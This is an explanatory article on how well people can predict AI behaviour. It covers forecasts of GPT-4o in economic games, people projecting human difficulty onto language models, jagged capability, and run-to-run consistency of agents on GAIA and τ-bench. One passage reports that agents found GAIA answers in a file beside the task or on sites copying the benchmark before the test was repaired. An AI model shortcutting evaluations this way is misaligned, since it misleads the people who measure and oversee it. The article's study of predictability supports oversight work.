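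| Decision | AI: predicted | AI: actual | People: predicted | People: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 51.2 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| Tokens bet at a 35% chance of tripling, out of 100 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| Tokens bet at a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake, out of 200 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
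| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, 0 to 100 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

People expected GPT-4o to cooperate at almost the same rate that participants in *Algorithm exploitation* had expected from the AI, and this time they were wrong by 41 percentage points. In every problem, the average forecast for the AI was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's.

But the averages exaggerate how well people predict each other. In both experiments, participants who gave away more tokens also predicted that others would give away more. If everyone assumes that others are like them, individual forecasts will be scattered, but their average will almost automatically match the average human choice. The same assumption doesn't make the average forecast of the AI's choices accurate.

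A supervisor makes a single forecast, not an average of 300, so the spread of individual forecasts matters. For the 100-token gift, a rough estimate from the published means and standard deviations puts the typical individual error (the root mean square) at about 31 tokens for the AI and 21 for people. The error is therefore about one and a half times as large for the AI, whereas the error in the average forecast is about four times as large (17 tokens compared with 4).

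The two groups of forecasters were also not quite comparable. He and colleagues recruited them eight months apart, and the groups' average ages were 37 and 44. GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and a newer model that reasons before answering may well choose differently. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this model and these instructions, though forecasters may still predict from their own choices when the model or instructions change.

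People don't always expect an AI to be like them. In the last game in the table, known as a beauty contest, all players choose zero if they reason it through and expect the others to do the same. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paid experiment in which participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people. Many more chose zero, and the shift came mainly from people who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their tendency to cooperate.

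The accuracy of this forecast depends on what the models chose. GPT-4o averaged 24 in the experiment by He and colleagues, so a player who expected zero from that model would have guessed too low, while the participants who predicted 49 guessed too high.

"Expect" can also mean something closer to "demand". Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people how socially appropriate it was for a language model to split money in various ways on a person's behalf. People judged the model's offers less appropriate than the same offers from a human. These judgments help explain why someone might be angry with an AI, but they don't measure how well that person would predict its offer.

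### Regular behaviour that still surprises people

GPT-4o behaved consistently in these games. It defected in the prisoner's dilemma about nine times out of ten, so anyone who knew that could predict it well. Forecasting a 10 per cent chance of cooperation would give an expected Brier score of 0.09. The participants' average forecast of 51 per cent scores 0.26, slightly worse than always answering "50 per cent".

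Human players are harder to predict in this sense because they were nearly evenly split. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate of 55 per cent would score 0.25 on a randomly chosen person, and the participants' average forecast did practically as well. By this measure, participants were only a little worse at predicting a single choice by the AI than one by a person. But knowing the AI's true rate would have cut their error on the AI by about two-thirds, while knowing the human rate would not have helped much in predicting a person.

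They lacked that fact because they reasoned from human motives, and GPT-4o's choices don't fit any familiar one. It gave away almost half its tokens when it could have kept them all. An observer who saw this would probably think it generous and expect it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as a generous person might well do.

GPT-4o also gave more when the stranger received more for each token, a pattern that people missed. It gave 39 out of 100 tokens when the stranger received half a token for each one given up, 49 when the stranger received one, and 64 when the stranger received two. This is reasonable for anyone who wants a gift to do as much good as possible. Human participants gave about the same amount at each rate (28, 27 and 29 tokens), and they predicted that the AI would also vary its gifts only slightly (30, 32 and 33).

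Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha gave people and several language models the same decisions about risk and trade-offs, in a wider comparison that NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises. When the scenarios were identical, the models' choices varied much less than people's, but they often changed more than people's when the researchers altered a small detail.

The low variation favours the AI, since a supervisor who has seen a model handle a case can expect much the same next time. Part of the human variation presumably comes from differences between people, though, which doesn't affect a supervisor who has worked with one colleague for years. The sharp reactions are more worrying. A supervisor who has learned what the model does in one case may assume it will do the same in a case that looks equivalent, because a person would.

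### Other drivers and pedestrians

Road users constantly predict what others will do. A driver slows down behind a car that seems about to turn, and a pedestrian steps out when an approaching car seems to be stopping. An automated car might brake for a plastic bag that a human driver would ignore, and even if it did so every time, the driver behind would still be surprised.

Rear-end crashes are hard to interpret as evidence of this, because they can make up a larger share of automated cars' crashes even when automated cars are hit from behind less often. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits the car from behind. Automated cars have 40 crashes over the same distance, 24 of them from behind. Being hit from behind accounts for 60 per cent of the automated cars' crashes and 30 per cent of the human-driven cars', because the automated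 cars have so few crashes of other kinds.

Even a higher crash rate per mile could have causes other than unpredictable braking. A company that tests automated cars may have to report a minor bump that two private drivers would settle between themselves. If the cars mostly work in busy city centres, they will meet more stop-and-go traffic than the average car. And a driver who is looking at a phone can hit the car in front even if its braking was predictable. Comparing automated and human-driven cars on the same streets, under the same reporting rules, would deal with the first two problems but not the third.

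A direct test would look more like the lunar lander experiment. Researchers could film human-driven and automated cars approaching the same crossing, stop each clip a few seconds early, and ask pedestrians whether the car will give way. This test would also count the many times people predicted correctly, whereas crash records contain only cases where something went wrong.

If automated cars reliably give way, people may predict them very well and take advantage of them. Karpus and colleagues raise this possibility with the example of a driver deciding whether to let a self-driving car in from a side road. Their data come from games, not traffic, but they suggest that drivers might refuse to let the car in even when they expect it to cooperate.

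### What widens or narrows the gap

How well people can predict a system seems to depend more on whether its strategy is familiar than on whether it is an AI. People predicted AlexNet's answers well because they saw some of the same likenesses it responded to, and the Hanabi players found an agent built on human habits as predictable as a person. Observers were surprised when a system pursued a score or weighed a gift differently from how they would have. This fits Kandul and colleagues' explanation of the lunar lander result, although none of these experiments varied only the strategy.

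A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of AI were better at predicting GPT-4o's behaviour. This may be because people who use a chatbot for tasks like drafting emails rarely write down predictions of what it will do and check them.

Feedback ought to work better, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in the strategy game saw the AI's actual move after each prediction but did not improve over the 14 points, which were few and varied enough to give them little chance to learn a pattern. Practice with feedback also helped little with most of the post-ranking algorithms that Popowski and colleagues tested. Feedback probably helps most when the correct rule is one that people would think of anyway.

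More information can make predictions worse. At three points in the strategy game, participants with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate, and those with none were the most accurate. Some of the participants with both kinds complained that they couldn't tell which charts and maps mattered.

The number of possible actions affects how hard the task is and how researchers have to score it. Random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time with four options and less than 3 per cent with 36. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that with many options almost every answer is wrong, which can hide real differences between groups. In a test of human and AI players, predictions for both might score close to zero, making the players seem equally unpredictable.

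They solve this by giving partial credit. The AI they studied plays a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares and assigns a value to every possible move. Someone who predicts the move it rated second has understood more than someone who predicts the move it rated thirtieth, and gets a better score. Human players don't produce such a list, so a human benchmark would need another way to judge near misses, perhaps a strong program that rates both players' moves.

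Partial credit has a drawback for supervision, because two actions that an AI values almost equally may have very different consequences. The agent tidying the customer database might value merging two duplicate records and deleting both almost equally. If a supervisor predicted a merge and the agent deleted both records, the prediction would still get almost full marks, even though the customer's data was lost.

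## Predicting which questions a language model will get right

Nobody can try a language model on every question before using it. A supervisor sees it answer some questions and infers what else it can do, as a manager does with a new employee. If an accountant has handled a difficult tax return well, the manager is unlikely to check whether they can add up a column of figures. This inference works with people because almost everyone who can do the difficult task can also do the easy one. It is less reliable with language models, and researchers have measured how people make these inferences and where they go wrong.

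### Inferring from one answer to another

People who have seen a model answer one question use that question and answer as a shortcut for judging whether the model will get another question right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this shortcut the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

To measure how people generalise from one answer to another, the researchers showed them a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them a model's answer to a different question, without naming the model, and asked for a revised estimate. The change in the estimate measured how far the person generalised. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The topics included law, chemistry and puzzles about footballers swapping positions.

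In a pilot with random pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimate, which is sensible because knowing about a television sitcom has little to do with arithmetic. To find pairs that would change people's estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses so far and used it to pick most of the later pairs. BERT became fairly good at predicting whether people would revise an estimate, so people seem to generalise in regular ways. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one, which suggests that wrong answers have more effect.

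Some of these inferences failed badly with Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. People who saw it work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It kept track of the players in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong.

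### How a better model can do worse in use

These errors matter because people decide which questions to give a model. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model's score is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where f(x) is the model's answer to question x, t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the question's share of the benchmark. Vafa and colleagues replace that share with h(x|f), the question's share of the work that people choose to delegate to model f:

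Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

A better model answers more questions correctly, which raises this score. But it may also lead people to delegate questions that it can't answer, which lowers the score.

In their example, two models can both do all arithmetic. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly infers that Model 1 is only good for arithmetic and gives it nothing else. After seeing Model 2 succeed at multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, Model 1 answers 100 and gets them all right, while Model 2 answers 300 and gets 100 wrong. Model 2's accuracy in use is therefore 67 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for Model 1, even though it can answer every question that Model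 1 can.

Model 2 also gives twice as many right answers, so it is more useful when the user can safely discard the wrong ones. Model 1 is better when a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the answers go straight into the design of a bridge.

To see how real models compare, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs with a formula that includes this cost:

ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person who loses α from a wrong answer and gains 1 from a right one should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50 per cent, and with α = 99 it is 99 per cent. The researchers then divided by the highest score possible for each model, so that all scores fall between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the eight models,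 where higher is better:

| Threshold for using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

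The reversal is small, though. At the strictest threshold, GPT-4 is only 0.013 behind Alpaca, a much weaker model. The comparison also uses BERT's estimates of what people would think, for 500 sampled pairs of questions, rather than answers people gave about these models.

The scoring also leaves out how often each model is wrong. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 or 0.39 means they would be a little over 60 per cent confident in those answers, whether the model was GPT-4 or Alpaca. But if the stronger model is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and the weaker one on 60, and people accept about 60 per cent of the wrong answers from each, they accept 12 from the stronger model and 36 from the weaker. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes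 than a weak model's, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 would have done more harm.

### Human difficulty as a guide

People who can't test a model on a question often go by how hard the question looks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) checked how well this works for 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The questions included sums, anagrams, geography, science, and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, calibrated to survey participants' estimates of the percentage of people who would get it wrong.

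Difficulty turned out to be a useful guide. As it rose, every model got fewer questions right. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could stop checking. None of the Llama models reached 60 per cent on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and did not clearly improve on the easy ones. (An exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.)

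Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and they didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were hard. They were reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check because someone who can't unscramble a word can still see whether the letters match. Newer models had also largely stopped giving the evasive or meaningless replies that once made failures obvious to users, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

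Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that how hard people found a maths problem barely predicted whether GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, would solve it. They gave the model 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and had adults attempt the same problems. GPT-3.5 got 82 per cent right and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Human difficulty explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in GPT-3.5's results and 0.9 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's.

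The two studies probably disagree largely because their questions cover different ranges of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues included 100-digit sums and 20-letter anagrams that almost no one could solve, whereas the school test stops at the end of high school. Difficulty may separate trivial questions from nearly impossible ones but be of little use for predicting which questions in between a model will get right, and those are the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

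### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's chance of solving each of ten problems, and asked 222 others the same about a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. For a person, the figures were 85 and 30 per cent. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people, but they still expected it to do worse on the problems people find harder.

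The researchers call this human projection and express it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI)

The forecaster judges the AI on its own terms when λ is 0, and as a person, perhaps a very able one, when λ is 1. He et al. use a similar term, "anthropomorphic projection", for their participants' tendency to overestimate how closely GPT-4o's choices resembled people's.

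Because the experiment had a human benchmark, it also gives an estimate of how much more predictable people were than ChatGPT. When a forecast was 10 points higher, a person's success rate was about 6 points higher, but ChatGPT's was less than 1 point higher. The forecasts explained 39 per cent of the variation in human results and 0.2 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's. The second comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human result for each problem was an average over about 40 people, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to explain. The first comparison, which averaging doesn't affect in the same way, still shows a large gap.

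Projection also affects what people learn from a result. Participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their forecast for another. According to the published regression, a success on a problem that 87 per cent of people get wrong raised their forecasts about 13 points more than a success on one that 7 per cent get wrong. A failure on an easy problem lowered forecasts about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions would make sense for a student, but for a model that fails a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, failing an easy problem is no more informative than failing a hard one.

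Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to delegate a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the blue problems and 23 per cent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55 per cent of participants settled on that policy and 34 per cent gave the AI everything. When the instructions described it as a "black box", 73 per cent settled on the best policy and 15 per cent gave the AI everything. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to treat success at hard problems as proof of success at easy ones.

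Projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some unhelpful answers from a parenting chatbot. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, might be told where to install the seat or which baby food is best. A person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw mistakes like the first, 49 per cent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger mistakes. The chatbot was accurate most of the time, so the parents who turned away from it may have read too much into how odd its errors were.

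### Jagged capability in newer models

Researchers call a model's capability jagged when it can do some hard tasks but fails at easier ones that seem closely related. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the 2023 study *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, found that highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it.

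"Easy" here means easy for people. If someone ranked tasks by how hard they are for a language model, human ability would look jagged too. Jagged capability isn't random. A user who knew that Model 2 couldn't do single-variable calculus could avoid the problem completely, but nothing in their experience of other people would lead them to suspect this weakness.

All the models in the experiments above date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in models from 2024, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, but these examples are anecdotal and also out of date. In more recent tests, models perform much better, but their errors still only partly match what people find difficult.

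van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, *advocaat* can be a football coach's surname, a drink or a lawyer. Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54 per cent of their answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, got 88.8 per cent right with its maximum amount of reasoning. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of people who solved a puzzle.

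| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4o, 2024 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.8 | 72.5 |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 45.4 | 90.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 62.6 | 93.4 |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.1 | 95.3 |

How hard people find a puzzle still helps predict whether GPT-5.6 Sol will fail on it. The model was about six times as likely to fail on a puzzle that nobody solved as on one that everybody solved, and more than half of its errors came from the 43 puzzles in the top row. But a supervisor who assumed it would fail wherever people fail would have been wrong about 72.5 per cent of those puzzles.

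The human results improve forecasts of which puzzles a model will solve, as measured by Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who knew only GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy, and forecast 88.8 per cent for every puzzle, would score about 0.099. Someone who knew how many people had solved each puzzle, and used the rates in the table, would score about 0.092, an improvement of 7 per cent. For GPT-4o, the same information improves the score by 12 per cent, from 0.246 to 0.216. Both improvements are slightly overstated because the rates come from the same puzzles. The human results helped more in forecasting the older model, which failed often, than the newer one. This hints that human difficulty becomes a less useful guide as models improve, but the evidence covers only two models and one kind of puzzle.

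van Noord and Voors didn't ask anyone to forecast the models' answers, so their study measures agreement about difficulty and not people's ability to predict. Forecasters might do worse than the calculation suggests, since they would have to guess how many people could solve each puzzle.

The agreement was also modest in a word game. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave models 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. They had results from 10,000 human players for each puzzle. The correlation between a word's difficulty for people and its difficulty for a model ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

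The models nearly always missed some words that nearly every player found. On average, 91 per cent of players found "data", but the models missed it 94 per cent of the time. The models' figure looks worse than it is because it pools 39 versions and settings, 30 of them from Qwen3, a family of fairly small open models. The best Qwen3 model found only 23 per cent of all valid words, so these models missed most words, easy or hard. The human players could also use hints. Even so, someone who saw one of these models find an obscure seven-letter word would hardly expect it to miss "data".

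Knowing which subjects a model is strong in may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well models estimate unknown facts about individual cases in a dataset. A model's performance varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset, and expertise in the subject didn't explain the variation. So if a model is good at predicting which customers will cancel, a company can't assume it will also be good at predicting which ones will pay late.

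People can still judge difficulty for a model better than the model itself can. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, experts' difficulty ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated its success on coding tasks.

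### Testing forecasts before relying on them

An organisation can find out fairly cheaply whether its own staff can predict a particular model. Suppose the company with the customer database wants a language model to answer questions about customers' accounts. It should first draw perhaps 400 questions at random from those that staff dealt with last year. Someone picking questions by hand will tend to choose interesting ones and leave out the dull, easy ones, where a failure would be most surprising. Several employees should answer the questions without the model to show how hard each one is for people.

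The company then sets 100 of the questions aside as examples. Forecasters see some of these with the model's answers, marked right or wrong, much as they would see its successes and mistakes in their first days of using it. For each of the other 300 questions, they write down the probability that the model will get it right. They have to do this before seeing its answers, since a fluent answer can make people overestimate its accuracy. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should mark the model's answers. To measure the gap in predictability between the model and a person, a second group can forecast how a colleague will do on the same questions.

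The forecasts need to beat a constant guess, which gives every question the same probability. That probability should come from the 100 examples, because taking it from the test results would use information the forecasters didn't have. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a constant guess of 90 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and forecasters who score 0.11 would have done better to guess 90 per cent every time.

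Forecasters who expect a language model to do worse on harder problems can easily end up less accurate than if they had always given its average success rate. In the school mathematics experiment, ChatGPT succeeded about 82 per cent of the time on easy and hard problems alike. A forecaster who gave the typical answers, 90 per cent for the easiest problems and 65 per cent for the hardest, would have an expected Brier score of about 0.165 on an even mix of the two. Always answering "82 per cent" would score 0.148, which is better because lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

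An average score can hide the failures that matter most, so the company should also list every question the model got wrong even though all the employees answered it correctly and forecasters were confident the model would too. In everyday use, nobody would think to check the model's answers to these questions.

Finding such failures takes many easy questions. In the Dutch test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the equivalent of about three of the 57 puzzles that everyone solved, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If a model makes no mistakes on 60 easy questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent (using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 easy questions without a mistake.

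When the model gets several easy questions wrong, the company can look for something those questions share, such as accounts in two currencies. It should then test that explanation on new questions, because any three failures are likely to have something in common by chance. If the pattern holds, staff can stop giving the model questions of that kind. They will need to repeat the test when the developer updates the model or when they want to use it for a different kind of question.

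## Measuring whether a system repeats its behaviour

A language model can answer a question correctly and get the same question wrong a few minutes later. A company that tests a model on last year's customer questions will normally ask each question once, which doesn't show how often this happens. If the answer is right, staff may assume that the model would get the same question right next week, as they would assume of a colleague.

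Rabanser and colleagues illustrate poor consistency with an airline's customer service agent that, given the same request and the same policy five times, approves a refund three times and refuses it twice. A supervisor who had watched one of the approvals would have little idea what the agent would tell the next customer with that request.

### Running each task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the final answer has to match the answer key. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers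 had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Every agent attempted every task five times. To see whether wording mattered, the researchers also had a language model write five casual paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations typical of real users.

The researchers later had to repair the GAIA test. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, agents could find the answers in a file stored next to the task, and many went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. An agent that found the answer this way on two runs out of five would have looked inconsistent for a reason unrelated to the task. The final results come from a version of the test that blocks these routes.

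### Why the same input can give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so five runs should be identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model where this was possible, but the runs still differed.

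Rounding is one reason a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so the order of an addition can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model adds up a great many such numbers, and the order can depend on how many other people's requests the server is handling. This usually makes no difference to the output, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text. An agent might then search for something else, open another page and spend the rest of the run on a different approach.

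The variation probably has causes besides arithmetic. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings, which may leave some chance in the choice of words. Web pages can change between runs, and the simulated customer may not phrase a reply the same way twice. The test therefore measures variation in the whole set-up, which is what a supervisor has to deal with, but not how much of it comes from the model. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent might need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, in which case these results might overestimate its reliability.

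### Scoring outcomes

The score for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, so four successes out of five looked as erratic as three. Readers of the preprint spotted the mistake, and Princeton University explains the correction on its website. Consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the later ones.

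The formula is easier to interpret in terms of pairs of runs. The chance that two runs of the same task have the same result is p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the score, (2p − 1)². On a task with a score of 0.64, two runs agree 82 per cent of the time.

Suppose one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task. Each task scores (0.8)², so the agent's consistency is 0.64. Another agent always succeeds on 90 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The two agents are equally accurate, but testing the second is much more informative, because once it has failed at a task, a supervisor knows that it will fail at that task again.

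A supervisor may still predict the second agent no better than the first on a task that neither has attempted. Unless they know what the difficult 10 per cent of tasks have in common, their best forecast for either agent is a 90 per cent chance of success, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Consistency limits how accurate the forecasts could become. A supervisor who knew each agent's success rate on every task would have an expected Brier score of (1 − C)/4, which is 0.09 for the first agent and zero for the second.

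Five runs are also too few to measure p accurately, and the error pushes scores upwards. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.8, its true score is 0.36. But with five runs, all of them will succeed about a third of the time, and the task then scores 1. The expected score with K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

which for p = 0.8 and K = 5 is 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. Even an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2. This can be corrected, because the average over many tasks is inflated in the same way: if m is the measured score, (5m − 1)/4 is an unbiased estimate of the true one, provided the runs are independent.

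### How consistent the agents were

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low across all the models, and that agents often fail on one run at a task they solved on another. The difference between solving a task at least once in five runs and solving it every time is large. (An agent with a 90 per cent chance on each run would succeed five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time.)

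The scores on the project's website combine both benchmarks and range from 0.55 to 0.87. The table shows six of the 15 agents. Its third column gives the score expected from an agent with the same accuracy but an equal chance of success on every task. The last column gives a corrected estimate of how often two runs of a task have the same result. Both columns are approximate because an agent's accuracy can differ between the benchmarks.

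| Accuracy (%) | Measured outcome consistency | Expected if every task were equally hard | Two runs agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 91 |
| 79.0 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 92 |
| 66.5 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 81 |
| 50.3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 72 |
| 27.6 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 81 |
| 16.7 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 88 |

Every agent scored well above the figure in the third column, so a good part of each agent's failures came from particular tasks that it kept failing. For the agent with 79 per cent accuracy, forecasting a 79 per cent chance of success on every task would give a Brier score of about 0.17, while someone who knew its success rate on each task could get down to about 0.04. Most of its failures were therefore predictable in principle, at least on tasks it had attempted before. This is more encouraging than the researchers' summary, although disagreement in one pair of runs out of twelve would still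 be a lot for a system that issues refunds.

A model can be highly consistent and still perform badly. On the 26 airline tasks, the oldest model in the study succeeded 20.5 per cent of the time and had a consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's results page for the model, *Claude 3 Haiku*. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its consistency would have been about 0.48. It mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly, which makes it predictable but not very useful.

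Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one still partly depends on it. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy can't have a true score below 0.64, however its failures are distributed, while an agent with 50 per cent accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. This probably helps explain why the agent that succeeded half the time has the lowest score in the table. A fair comparison needs agents of similar accuracy, or at least a baseline like the one in the third column.

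This complicates another of the study's findings, that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. On the website, however, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, though their accuracy explains some of that lead. The pattern the study reports may be clearer between large and small models from the same company, or in the order of actions, than in the combined results.

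Small differences between models mean little, because with 26 airline tasks, a single task that goes from five successes to three lowers the average by 0.04.

### The same actions in a different order

Two successful runs can still differ in ways that matter to someone monitoring the system. Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in each pair of runs using two measures, and average each one over all pairs and tasks.

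The first measure ignores the order of actions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare what share of each run's actions were searches, database queries and so on. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common, and the score is 1 minus the average divergence. The second measure uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. This distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence, and the result is subtracted from 1.

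An agent that fulfils orders might verify the customer, check the stock, charge the card and dispatch the goods on one run, then charge the card before checking the stock on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four actions, so the score for order is 0.5. Both runs end the same way if the item is in stock. If the item has sold out, or a supervisor stops the agent halfway, the agent will already have charged the customer on the second run but not on the first.

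Across the 15 agents, scores for the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern, meaning that agents choose similar actions but vary the sequence. The order score can never be higher than the mix score because of how the two are built, and because two runs with different mixes of actions can't have the same order. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction. For most agents it was between 0.10 and 0.17, so reordering was common.

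Neither measure accounts for what the actions do. Swapping two harmless searches lowers the score as much as charging a card too early. For an agent that changes records, a supervisor would learn more by listing the few orderings that must never occur, such as deleting before backing up, and counting how often each one does.

Agents also used different amounts of text and computing on the same question, and the differences were especially large on GAIA. This makes it harder to use a run's length as a warning, since a long run may be normal for that task.

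### Rewording the task

People rarely phrase a request the same way twice, so repeating a prompt word for word is an easier test than ordinary use. One user might ask for "the population of the capital city" of a country, and another might type the same question in lower case with words missing. To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the original tasks and cap the result at 1.

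Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the lowest-scoring agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Newer models generally did a little better. Oddly, most agents handled simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, better than a change of wording.

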